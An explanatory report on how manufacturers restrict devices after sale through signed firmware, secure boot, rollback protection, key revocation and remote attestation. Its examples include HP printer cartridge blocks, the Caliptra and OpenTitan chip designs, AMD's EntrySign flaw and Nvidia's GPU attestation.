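# Restricting hardware after sale through signed firmware updates, and the owner's consent

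## What does it take to restrict a device after it has been sold?

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. Printers, phones, cars and data-centre chips all run it, and manufacturers often update it for years after the sale. Many of these devices run only firmware that carries their manufacturer's digital signature. Whoever holds the signing key can therefore add or remove functions on a device that someone else now owns. AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, also depend on firmware, so a government that wanted to limit chips already in data centres might try to do it through a firmware update. Household printers are a simpler example of how this works.

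On 29 January 2026 HP released firmware version 2602A/B, which affected at least 11 printer models, according to Jacobs in *HP's ink-blocking firmware may violate new global sustainability rules*. One was the OfficeJet Pro 7720, a wide-format printer that HP had introduced nearly nine years earlier. Some cartridges that had worked in these printers then stopped working, according to a statement by the International Imaging Technology Council in RTM World's *I-ITC Claims HP Firmware Update Disabled Select Cartridges*. The council is a trade group for companies that refill and rebuild used cartridges, so it has money at stake. But HP itself warns on its support page that updates can block cartridges with non-HP chips, "including cartridges that work today".

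The block works through a small security chip on each cartridge. The printer communicates with the chip, and the firmware determines which chips the printer accepts. HP calls this dynamic security. A refilled cartridge that keeps its original HP chip should still work, so the dispute is over cartridges with another maker's chip or altered circuitry. Only the rule for accepting a cartridge changed, and the printer's mechanical parts stayed the same.

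Suppose a small architecture practice bought one of these printers. HP is the manufacturer, the practice is the owner because it holds title to the machine, and the employee who sends drawings to it is the user. The signing authority is whoever holds the private key used to sign firmware that the device will accept, which for most products is the manufacturer. The owner and user can also belong to different organizations, as when a company rents computing time from a cloud provider and uses chips it does not own.

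*A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021), a document from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, separates the author of the firmware from the operator who runs a fleet of devices day to day. A "trust provisioning authority" decides whose keys a device will accept and what each key permits. The manufacturer typically takes that role too, and may choose to keep full control over updates. In this scheme, owners reach their devices indirectly, through the operator.

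### Hashes and signatures

A digital signature is a string of bits that only one party can produce and anyone can check. The signer usually starts with a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short digest. NIST, the US government's standards agency, specifies hash functions with digests of 160 to 512 bits, while the firmware of a larger connected device can fill several megabytes. Nobody can feasibly construct a file that matches a given digest or find two files with the same digest. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly produces a different digest.

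The signer also needs a pair of mathematically linked keys. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer keeps the private key, sk, secret and uses it to make signatures, while anyone may know the public key, pk, which is used to check them. The signer hashes the firmware file, m, with the hash function H, computes the signature s = Sign(sk, H(m)), and sends out m and s together. The device hashes the file it receives and accepts it only if Verify(pk, H(m), s) is true. If someone flips one bit of m in transit, the digest no longer matches, so the check fails and the device rejects the file.

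An owner who has the firmware file, its signature and the public key still cannot sign their own version. The manufacturer normally puts the public key into the device before the sale, which determines whose signatures the device will accept. Later checks rely on this key, including secure boot, which verifies signatures each time the device starts, and rollback protection, which blocks a return to older versions.

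In Moran and colleagues' architecture, the signature covers a manifest, a short description that accompanies the firmware. The manifest can specify a vendor, a class of product or an individual device, so a signing authority can aim an update at one model or one machine.

A valid signature shows that code has not changed since it was signed and that a known party controlled it at that time. The NIST paper *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) advises signers to confirm that whoever submits code has the authority to do so, and notes that two or more people may have to approve a signature. These steps establish authorisation within the signer's own system, not the owner's consent, so firmware that blocks a cartridge passes the signature check just as firmware that repairs a fault does. Malicious firmware signed with a stolen private key would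 also pass, which is why NIST says the security of the whole scheme depends on keeping that key secret.

### Three ways to restrict a sold device

A signing authority can restrict a device that has already been sold by replacing its firmware, withholding a service until the device updates, or letting an authorisation the device needs expire. These methods differ most in what happens when the owner disconnects the device from the network or does nothing.

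HP's January 2026 release replaced printer firmware. Before the new firmware can be installed, the file has to reach the printer and pass the signature check, and something has to trigger the installation. Moran and colleagues allow the trigger to come from a server or from the device itself, and they note that the user may sometimes have to confirm. An owner who disconnects the printer beforehand keeps the old firmware, and the printer continues to accept the same cartridges. HP states that most of its printers can either update automatically or notify the owner and offer a choice, so an owner who does nothing in effect accepts the update if automatic updates are on.

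Some owners have managed to undo a firmware restriction. Ortiz (2026), in *Should You Update Your Printer's Firmware?*, mentions a Reddit user who got third-party ink working again in an Epson XP-4200, and gives recovery mode and older firmware as the remedies that owners have found. That is one anecdote about one model, and rollback protection is designed to stop owners from reinstalling older firmware. Ortiz also reports a general consensus among printer owners against updating a printer that works, but points out that a printer on a home Wi-Fi network is open to malware and needs its security fixes.

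A manufacturer can put pressure on owners without changing the device, by withholding a service from those who refuse updates. HP requires automatic updates from anyone who enrols in Instant Ink, its ink subscription, or uses its ePrint service. An owner who refuses can still print but goes without the service. The pressure depends on how much the owner wants the service, and may be very slight for a household near a shop that sells ink. The British consumer organisation Which? warns that HP could, in principle, add dynamic security to an older printer when its owner signs up for Instant Ink, and that the change is unlikely to be reversible. If so, the subscription is also a way to get new firmware into printers whose owners would not otherwise have updated them. To enforce such a condition, a provider has to know what firmware each device runs. A tampered device could report a false version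 number, and the usual safeguard is remote attestation, a signed report from the device's own hardware.

An owner cannot avoid a restriction by keeping a device offline if its authorisation expires without a connection. Canon USA's *PIXMA Print Plan Service Terms and Conditions* (2024), which the company has since updated, cover a subscription with special cartridges. If a printer with one of these cartridges installed loses its internet connection, it stops after a limited number of pages, and the plan cartridges will not print again until the owner reconnects. Canon USA can also suspend the cartridges when a card payment fails. Consumer Reports found that cartridges from HP's Instant Ink subscription stop working once the billing cycle ends after a cancellation. HP's *Instant Ink Terms of Service for Consumer & Business Customers* also allow HP to monitor page counts and cartridge status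 remotely.

Disconnecting a device protects its owner against new firmware, but here it triggers the restriction. If the authorisation needs renewing, failing to renew it also triggers the restriction, so the device can become restricted without anyone sending it anything.

The device must already contain the check for a valid authorisation, however, as the printers that Canon sells for its plan do. To impose an expiry date on machines sold without this check, a manufacturer would first have to add it, which it could do only by replacing the firmware. Expiry is the most forceful of these methods, but on such machines it depends on a firmware update, the method that owners can most easily block.

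### Fix, restriction, kill switch and backdoor

The signature check does not assess what an update does, so the usual labels for an update have to depend on how the code affects the owner and what the owner knows about it.

A security fix closes a hole that an attacker could use without restricting what the owner can do. HP issued one for a flaw that exposed many of its inkjet printers to hacking. The list of models published by Which? includes the OfficeJet Pro 7720, which firmware 2602A/B also affected, so HP can send the same printer both a security fix and an update that blocks some cartridges.

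A restriction takes away something the owner could otherwise do and leaves the rest of the device working. For example, HP offered a cloud service called HP+ on certain printers launched between 2021 and 2025. Owners who joined had to use original HP ink for the life of the printer, and in return they got a free three-month trial of Instant Ink and an extra year of warranty. These owners agreed to the restriction, at least formally, when they set up the printer.

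A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a device. Canon's ink subscription comes close, because Canon USA can disable the plan cartridges when a payment fails. The printer still works with ordinary cartridges as long as no plan cartridge is in it, whereas a full kill switch would stop the printer whatever ink it held.

A hidden backdoor is a way into the device that the owner does not know about. Suppose a manufacturer added an undocumented command to a routine update, and the command shut the printer down when it received a certain message. If the manufacturer described the same command in the manual, it would be only a kill switch, because it would no longer be concealed. A signature on the update does not rule out a concealed command.

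It is hard to draw a firm technical line between updates and backdoors. Moran and colleagues describe an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution", and an intruder also wants remote code execution. The difference is authorisation, and on most devices it is the manufacturer's authorisation that counts.

Version 2602A/B restricts the printer, but it is harder to tell whether it also fixes a security problem. HP says dynamic security protects customers from counterfeits and possible cyber threats. Critics call it digital rights management, a technical lock that serves the seller. Tricia Judge, the trade group's executive director, told reporters that HP was alone in using firmware updates to trigger such lockouts and then citing security as the reason. The update would count as a fix if a non-HP chip could really be used to attack a printer, but HP's support page refers only to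 "potential security risks".

After complaints in 2016, HP apologised for poor communication and issued an optional update that removed dynamic security, its block on cartridges with non-HP chips, from the affected printers. HP was evidently able to supply working firmware without the block, which weakens any suggestion that the two are inseparable, though it does not prove that non-HP chips are harmless. Owners can rarely accept part of an update and refuse the rest. HP describes its updates as adding features, guarding against threats and blocking cartridges, so an owner who declines one to keep using a cartridge also misses any fixes it includes.

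### Signing an update and getting it installed

Whoever holds the private signing key can make firmware that a device will accept, but another party may control whether it gets onto the device. In Moran and colleagues' architecture, the firmware's author cannot start an update directly, for security reasons, and the operator decides whether to deploy it. For critical infrastructure, they describe a stricter arrangement in which the device rejects any firmware not signed by both the author and the operator.

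On a home printer with automatic updates switched on, the manufacturer in effect has both powers. Moran and colleagues expect this for small connected devices, many of which have no screen for asking the user. For other devices, they expect updates to take account of the user's preferences and consent. Users can also consent long before an update. Subscribers to Canon's plan agree when they enrol that Canon USA may change their printer's firmware remotely and without notice, where the service or the law requires it. This agreement covers changes that subscribers could not have known about when they signed up.

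Where owners do control installation, they can refuse an update and keep the old firmware, but they cannot write a replacement that the device will run. The owners who wanted dynamic security removed in 2016 had to get the fix from HP.

The owner's ability to refuse an update matters most after the sale. Before the sale, a manufacturer can build in any check it likes, and a buyer who objects can choose another product. Afterwards, the owner has a working device that they have paid for, and has good reason to refuse an update if they hear it will take something away. A valid signature is not enough to get that update installed. The signing authority also needs the owner's agreement, an automatic update channel that the owner has left on, or a service that the owner is unwilling to lose.

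## How does a device decide which firmware to run?

A device decides which firmware to run through secure boot. Each stage of the start-up code checks the signature on the next stage before running it, and nobody can change the first stage after the chip leaves the factory. A new update has to pass these checks before it can run, and so does the old firmware if the owner wants to go back to it.

Two published designs set out the steps. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, intended for any chip in a cloud data centre, specifies a root of trust, the small fixed part of a chip on which all later checks depend. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes how Earl Grey, an open-source security chip, starts up. Proprietary chips may differ in the details.

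### From read-only code to running firmware

When a Caliptra chip powers on, it runs a short program, stored in read-only memory (ROM), that checks the firmware and starts it. OpenTitan's designers keep their ROM as simple as possible because nobody can correct a mistake in it later.

In the factory, the manufacturer burns a value into fuses that determines whose signatures the ROM accepts. A fuse is a memory bit that the manufacturer can write once and nobody can reset. Caliptra's fuses hold a 48-byte hash of the public keys instead of the full keys to save space, because a single key of one type that Caliptra supports takes up 2,592 bytes. The firmware file contains the full keys. If an attacker put a different key in the file, the hash of the keys would no longer match the fuses and the chip would reject the firmware.

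The ROM works through the file in roughly this order:

1. It hashes the list of the manufacturer's keys in the file and compares the result with the fuses.
2. It confirms that the key in use is on that list and that nobody has revoked it.
3. It checks the manufacturer's signature on the file's header.
4. It hashes the table of contents and compares the result with a hash in the header.
5. It hashes each piece of firmware and compares the results with hashes in the table.
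6. It compares the firmware's security version number with a counter in the fuses.

Caliptra's full procedure has twelve steps, partly because the ROM also checks a second signature, from the chip's owner.

Only the header carries signatures, which reduces the number the chip has to verify at start-up, according to the ROM specification for CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*. Hashes protect the table and the firmware. If someone alters the firmware, it no longer matches its hash in the table. If they also change the table to fit, the table no longer matches its hash in the header, and an altered header fails the signature check.

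When everything matches, the ROM writes a small table of information for the next stage and hands over control. That stage is the first code in the sequence that an update can replace. Caliptra's ROM makes the same checks when new firmware arrives while the chip is running, so a data centre can apply an update without restarting the machine.

OpenTitan divides control over which firmware runs between two organisations. The "Silicon Creator", which set up the chip at manufacture, signs an extension to the ROM. The ROM checks this extension, which then checks the owner's code against the owner's keys. The Silicon Creator can replace the extension after the sale, but the owner cannot. The chip can pass to a new owner with new keys, but its Silicon Creator remains the same for as long as the chip exists.

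The hand-over in OpenTitan also relies on memory protection. At first the hardware allows only the ROM's code to run. The ROM checks the extension and then allows it to run. Before starting the owner's code, the extension makes its own memory unwritable so that later code cannot tamper with the code that checked it. If the preferred copy of the extension fails its check, the ROM tries a second stored copy. If that fails too, the chip does not start.

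An OpenTitan signer can also aim an extension at particular chips, because the signature can cover a chip's identity number or its state.

### Why an accepted update can be irreversible

Suppose a manufacturer finds a security hole in version 6 of its firmware and fixes it in version 7. The signature on version 6 is still valid, so if a device checked only signatures, an attacker could reinstall version 6 and exploit the hole. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that only goes up. The device runs firmware only if the signature is valid and the security version number in the signed header is at least as high as the counter.

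A device whose counter is at 7 will not run version 6, even though the manufacturer signed it. Raising the counter to 8 burns a fuse that nobody can reset, so it permanently blocks version 7 too.

| Counter | Version 6 | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | refused | runs | runs |
| 8 | refused | refused | runs |

Suppose version 8 adds a restriction that the owner dislikes. While the counter is still at 7, the owner may be able to remove the restriction by reinstalling version 7. Once the counter reaches 8, the owner can run only version 8 or a later version signed by the manufacturer. The manufacturer can still remove the restriction by signing a version 9 without it, much as HP did in 2016 when it issued firmware without its cartridge block.

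A device can install version 8 without immediately raising the counter, because the start-up check only compares the two numbers and burning the fuse is a separate step. In OpenTitan, the owner's code can request a higher minimum version for the owner's own firmware, so the owner can decide when to give up the ability to return to older versions of that firmware.

Manufacturers have their own reasons to raise the counter rarely. Caliptra requires room for a count of at least 64, and monthly increases would use up that minimum in five years and four months. The security version number is separate from the ordinary release number, so a manufacturer can issue many releases without changing it, and the version check lets owners move freely between those releases. The specification says that being able to return to earlier firmware is critical for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Some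 companies prefer to manage rollback elsewhere in the machine, and a fuse can turn off Caliptra's version check for them.

An owner who returns to older firmware may lose access to stored data, even when the counter allows the return. Caliptra derives a separate secret key for each security version, which firmware can use to protect stored data. The chip computes the key for version 7 from the key for version 8 with a one-way function, K₇ = F(K₈), which nobody can feasibly reverse. Version 7 therefore cannot unlock data that version 8 protected with its own key, although version 8 can still use version 7's key.

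None of this affects a device that never updates. Its counter stays at 7, and it keeps starting version 7 no matter how many later versions the manufacturer signs. The manufacturer cannot raise the counter remotely unless the device already runs code that will do it. The chip also cannot force its owner to install an update. Caliptra's designers accept that someone with physical access can "trivially nullify any recovery or update capabilities".

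### Revoking a signing key

Rollback protection does not help if a thief copies the signing key, because the thief can put any version number on a forged file. The device has to reject all files signed with that key.

Caliptra allows for this by including spare keys on the list that its fuses protect. The list has room for four elliptic-curve keys, a type widely used today, plus either four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys. ML-DSA and LMS are newer signature methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Each key has its own revocation fuse. To replace a key, the manufacturer signs the next release with a spare, and the device then burns the old key's fuse.

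Revocation can also block old firmware. If the manufacturer signed version 7 with the first key and version 8 with the second, a device that revokes the first key will reject version 7 regardless of its counter value. Four elliptic-curve keys allow only three replacements, and a device that had revoked all four would run no firmware. Each LMS key can also make only a fixed number of signatures, which is 2¹⁵ (32,768) with Caliptra's settings.

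OpenTitan has four slots for each of two types of key, and each slot can go from blank to provisioned to revoked. According to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, the factory locks the keys but leaves their status records unlocked so that a chip can revoke a key in the field. But OpenTitan warns that the spare slots do not protect chips made before anyone knew a key had been stolen. A chip already in use accepts the stolen key until it runs code that revokes it, and the thief may reach the chip before that happens.

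### The expiry of Microsoft's 2011 certificates

Replacing keys on devices that people already own is a large job, as Microsoft found with Windows PCs. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes how a PC's firmware stores the certificates it trusts, which are public keys with a name and an expiry date attached. The Platform Key, which usually belongs to the hardware manufacturer, is at the top of the hierarchy. Below it are Key Enrollment Keys, whose holders can change the list of signers and software that the PC accepts before Windows starts and the list of those it refuses. Microsoft holds one of these keys on Windows PCs. Companies can replace the certificates after the sale because the lists, unlike fuses, are rewritable.

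All Windows PCs with Secure Boot carried the same Microsoft certificates from 2011, and three of those certificates expired in 2026. The certificate for signing changes to the two lists expired on 24 June. The one for other companies' boot loaders, the programs that start an operating system, expired on 27 June, and the one for Windows' own boot loader expired on 19 October.

PCs without the 2023 replacement certificates kept working. Microsoft said in its release notes of 14 July that these machines would still start and install standard updates, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft: Don't panic if you missed the Windows 11 Secure Boot update* (2026). *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* (2026), from the Czech news portal Centrum.cz, reported that the June expiry dates passed without mass failures. On 31 October, after the last of the three expiry dates, Windows Forum's *How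 to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows 10* (2026) still told readers that expired certificates do not stop Windows from starting.

An expiry date restricts a device only if the device is built to enforce it, as printers on Canon's ink subscription are. On PCs, the expiry limited what Microsoft could sign after that date, but the machines kept accepting boot software with older signatures.

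According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), PCs with only the 2011 certificates can no longer receive updates to the Windows boot manager or the list of refused software, or fixes for newly discovered flaws in the start-up process. Attackers can use old, vulnerable boot loaders that still have valid signatures, and a PC that can't update its list will keep trusting any that are discovered later. BlackLotus, malware that researchers discovered in 2023, used such loaders to get past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines until Microsoft revoked them.

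Nuno Costa of Microsoft warned that newer operating systems, firmware or hardware might also fail to load on these PCs over time, according to Maruccia's *Windows Secure Boot certificates are expiring after more than 15 years*. An owner who does nothing keeps a working machine, but it gradually becomes less safe and less compatible.

Some owners who wanted the new certificates could not get them. Versions of Windows that no longer receive updates do not get them unless the owner enrols in Microsoft's extended support programme, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026). Some older PCs need new firmware first, and Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, noted that they may not be able to install the certificate if their manufacturer no longer supplies updates. Microsoft also paused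 the change on certain machines with known faults, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026). In September, Microsoft was still extending the rollout and had not published how many PCs lacked the new certificates.

Replacing the certificates sometimes caused problems. Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026) describes an administrator of more than 7,000 HP laptops and workstations. Forcing the certificates onto test machines sent them into recovery mode, where Windows asks for the key to the encrypted disk. On one model, going back to the previous firmware fixed the problem. A raised rollback counter could have prevented this, which helps explain why large operators want to be able to go back.

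### When the algorithm ages

A new certificate is useful only if the device can check signatures made with it. Manufacturers can replace keys if they planned for it, but the method of checking may be stored in ROM, which can't be changed during the life of the chip.

In RSA, an older signature method, the public key contains a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key and sign whatever they like. PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) that the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, 829 bits since 2020, was broken twice in one month. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September. Both used AI coding agents, which adapted existing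 open-source software to run on graphics processors.

Old devices often matter because of their 1024-bit keys, the next common size above 896 bits. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, the fastest published method for ordinary computers, factoring a 1024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. A large data centre could do that much work. Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with fleets of data-centre GPUs.

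Suppose a device's ROM can check only 1024-bit RSA signatures. Its manufacturer cannot switch it to a longer key, and spare keys of the same length would be just as weak. Anyone who factored the key could sign firmware for every device that trusts it, so an intruder could install malware or an owner could remove a restriction.

Newer designs require two signatures made with different methods, so a forger has to break both. Caliptra pairs an elliptic-curve signature with ML-DSA or LMS. OpenTitan's secure boot document describes an elliptic-curve signature paired with ML-DSA, and the manufacturer can disable the ML-DSA check. The project's root-key document, however, lists SLH-DSA as the second method. A sufficiently large quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signature, and the device's security would then depend on the second signature alone.

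ML-DSA's security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results on lattice cryptography that an internal AI model had found, including a much faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm does not break ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant methods. On 3 December NIST, which publishes the ML-DSA standard, said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

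*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reported that unpublished discoveries about current cryptographic methods had led US officials to urge a faster switch away from them, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

A chip designer cannot wait for all of this to settle, because a chip made today may run for many years. LMS relies on hash functions rather than lattices, so a manufacturer that distrusts ML-DSA can choose LMS in Caliptra. But the choice is recorded in fuses, so it has to be right for as long as the chip is in use.

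### A fault in the check itself

An attacker who cannot forge a signature may try to defeat the check. One method is glitching, which briefly disturbs a chip's power or clock to disrupt a critical decision. Caliptra is designed to resist this by making such decisions more than once, but it is not designed to stop attackers who open up the chip. Both kinds of attack require physical access to each device, whereas a mistake in the checking scheme can affect every chip of the same design.

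AMD, one of the two main makers of PC and server processors, made such a mistake. Its processors run microcode, low-level instructions that AMD can correct with signed updates. Researchers at Google found that they could make the processors accept microcode that AMD had never signed. They reported the flaw, known as EntrySign, on 25 September 2024, and AMD and Google disclosed it on 3 February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025). An Asus update page had already leaked part of the news in January by mentioning a patch, according to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*.

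TechSpot reports that the fault was AMD's use of AES-CMAC, a function for authenticating messages between parties who share a secret key, in place of a proper hash function. Anyone who knows the key can construct different inputs that give the same result, which a proper hash function is designed to prevent. AMD's key was an example from NIST's public documentation, and AMD had used it since the first generation of its Zen processors. The researchers could therefore forge signatures without AMD's private signing key.

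The flaw affected Zen 1 to Zen 5 chips. AMD added Zen 5 to the list in April 2025, including both server and mainstream chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*. AMD's security bulletin rated the flaw high severity (7.2 out of 10). An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, which limits the danger on a well-run PC. The danger is greater in the cloud, where AMD sells a feature meant to protect a customer's virtual machine from whoever runs the server. A malicious administrator could load false microcode and bypass that protection.

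On a personal computer the administrator is usually the owner, so the same flaw let owners run microcode that AMD had not approved. AMD had received no reports of real attacks, according to *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a June 2025 advisory from the server manufacturer MiTAC.

The faulty loader sits in the processor's ROM, so AMD could not rewrite it. AMD instead supplied corrected microcode and a new signature format, which the computer's start-up firmware, the BIOS, has to load. AMD sent the first fixes for its server chips to computer manufacturers in December 2024, who then had to build them into BIOS updates for each model. *EntrySign* (2026), a notice from the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, warns that updating the operating system alone cannot fully solve the problem. Linux developers also added a check so that the system loads only microcode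 whose hash is on a list of known files.

Machines whose owners have not updated the BIOS still run, but they cannot verify microcode in the new format. AMD provides a last compatible version for these machines, from October 2025. They cannot load anything newer until the owner installs the BIOS update, if the manufacturer has made one for that model.

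## How can a manufacturer check a device from afar?

Secure boot determines what a device may run, but the result of the check stays inside the device, so the manufacturer cannot tell whether an owner installed firmware version 8 or kept version 7. The manufacturer could ask the device for its version number, but a tampered device could give a false one. The manufacturer therefore needs remote attestation, in which the device signs a report on its hardware and firmware with a key that the owner should not be able to access.

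### One exchange, step by step

*RFC 9334*, an informational document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), names the parties to a remote check. The attester is the device that has to prove something about itself. The verifier judges the device's report, called evidence, and issues an attestation result. The relying party uses that result to make a decision, such as whether to let the device onto a network. One organisation can play several of these roles.

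Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether a printer runs version 8 of its firmware, and the printer has a chip that supports attestation. The exchange would go like this:

1. The verifier sends the printer a nonce, an unpredictable random number that it has not used before.
2. The printer gathers its measurements. A measurement is usually a hash of a piece of firmware.
3. The printer signs the nonce and the measurements together with its private attestation key.
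4. The verifier checks the signature, and checks certificates from the manufacturer to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine device.
5. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of approved firmware.
6. The relying party receives the result and applies its own rules.

The printer sends the measurements M and the signature s = Sign(ak, H(n ‖ M)), where ak is the private attestation key, n is the nonce and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. An owner who has kept version 7 could replace its hash in M with the hash of version 8, but the signature would no longer match. Replaying a genuine report from another day would also fail, because its signature would cover the wrong nonce.

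Version 7 must also be unable to falsify reports about itself. Birkholz and colleagues describe a layered design in which code in read-only memory measures the next stage before starting it, and that stage measures the one after. No stage can change the measurement that an earlier stage took of it. They add that the user or owner of a device, such as a mobile phone, must often be unable to extract the attestation key, which could otherwise be used to forge reports.

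A nonce proves only that the device signed the report after the verifier requested it. The measurements may date from the last start-up, and the device's state can change just after it replies. To keep track of a device, a verifier has to request new reports repeatedly.

### When access depends on a passing report

A report gives someone control over the owner only when something the owner wants depends on it, because the report itself changes nothing on the device. Birkholz and colleagues write that systems that fail can be given reduced access, taken out of service or sent for repair. By default, the relying party assumes that a device does not comply until it receives a valid result, so refusing to send a report has the same effect as failing.

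A bank's systems might refuse to deal with a device in an unknown state. On Android phones, Google's Play Integrity service lets an app's developer check whether the phone is genuine and runs approved software. For the strictest verdict on Android 13 and later, Google also requires a security update from the past year. If a bank chose to require that verdict, a customer who had declined updates for two years would lose the banking app, although the phone would still make calls.

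The same condition could apply to a warranty or a sale. A manufacturer could refuse free repairs to a machine that reported unapproved firmware, and a second-hand buyer could ask for a passing report before paying. HP already requires its ink subscribers to accept automatic updates. With attestation, a company could enforce such a rule even against an owner who blocked the updates and faked the version number.

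RFC 9334 describes a case in which a manufacturer sells devices that contain a machine-learning model and wants to hide the model's details, possibly from the customers themselves. The manufacturer's server releases the key that decrypts the model only after the device passes a remote check. An owner who changes the firmware still has the hardware but can't use the model.

Another use is a watchdog, a timer in a protected part of the device that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh results. It is meant to defeat malware that blocks updates and holds devices to ransom, but a manufacturer could use the same timer against an owner who blocks updates. As with Canon's ink subscription, the manufacturer could rely on the timer only if the device already had it.

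A report can put more pressure on an owner who needs more from other people. A company that runs its own software on its own machines, on a private network, may not need a passing result from anyone.

### How Nvidia checks its data-centre GPUs

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators, built attestation into its data-centre GPUs for cloud customers. A hospital that rents a GPU, for example, may want to hide patient records from the company that runs the server. Confidential computing does this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the server's operating system cannot read. Attestation gives the customer proof that this protection is on before they send any data.

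Nvidia publishes only general descriptions of the system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed more of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) by intercepting traffic between the software and an H100, a GPU from the first generation with the full feature. Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into fuses in each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU derives a separate attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so a change in that firmware also changes the attestation key. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.

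The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, ending with Nvidia's root certificate. Two come from the GPU and three from its driver, the software that controls it. Because an attacker might have altered the driver, the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate. It also uses an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The nonce works as in the printer example, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI.

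The verifier uses the two version numbers to fetch two reference integrity manifests, which are files of approved hashes. Nvidia generates the manifests when it builds each driver and VBIOS release, then signs and hosts them. If any measurement doesn't match the manifests, the verifier determines that the GPU is not in the expected state. If all of them match, the user can switch the GPU to a ready state and start confidential work.

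Customers can run a verifier themselves or use Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which checks the evidence and returns a signed result. The fields in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* cover the nonce, any expired or revoked certificates, the firmware and driver versions, and whether secure boot is on. None of them is a rollback counter, so a passing result does not prove that the owner can no longer return to older firmware. Nvidia states that it collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity through the service, so it learns which GPU was checked and, unless the owner hides the address, roughly where the request came from.

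Other companies can take part in the checking. Intel describes two independent verifiers, its own service and Nvidia's, for servers that combine Intel processors with Nvidia GPUs. But Nvidia still supplies the GPU's manifests and decides which certificates to revoke. According to a 2025 version of Nvidia's *API Documentation*, a company also needs a commercial licence from Nvidia to build the attestation services into a paid product.

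Nvidia could use this arrangement to make a GPU fail its checks without sending it any code. It could revoke the GPU's certificate, or the certificate behind the manifest for an old firmware version. A GPU still running that version would then fail, although nothing on the chip had changed. The owner would lose any customer who insisted on a passing result. Software on the GPU might also stop working if it depends on a set-up Nvidia documents, in which a verifier releases secrets, such as the keys to encrypted software, only after evaluating the evidence. GPUs in the newer Blackwell generation withhold the keys for a confidential session until the attestation chain validates, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

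Confidential computing is optional, and a GPU with it turned off will run ordinary work without a passing report. For now, an owner whose GPU fails the check loses confidential workloads and the customers who want them, but the chip still runs.

A passing report, like a valid signature, does not rule out a concealed command, because the reference values come from the same company as the firmware. Outsiders have limited ways to look for one. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers in confidential mode, 1,042 fields still returned values to the server's operator. The researchers could not determine what these fields were for, because Nvidia does not document them, and they asked the company to explain.

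### Estimating location from signal delay

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation identifies a chip and its firmware but not where the machine is. Location matters to governments that restrict where AI chips may go, and the Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, concerns checks of this kind.

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can let an ordinary cloud customer verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a different machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this.

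A manufacturer can estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a server. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives t milliseconds after the server sends a message, the chip can be at most 200 × t / 2 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A round trip of 10 ms therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server.

Real networks make the estimate looser. Suppose a chip is 300 km away, but the cable route is 450 km long. The signal's round trip takes 4.5 ms, and if network equipment and signing the reply add 2 ms, the total is 6.5 ms. That result shows only that the chip is within 650 km. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes some of the delay from congestion, but not the delay from the longer route. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further, because the chip has to be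 within range of all of them.

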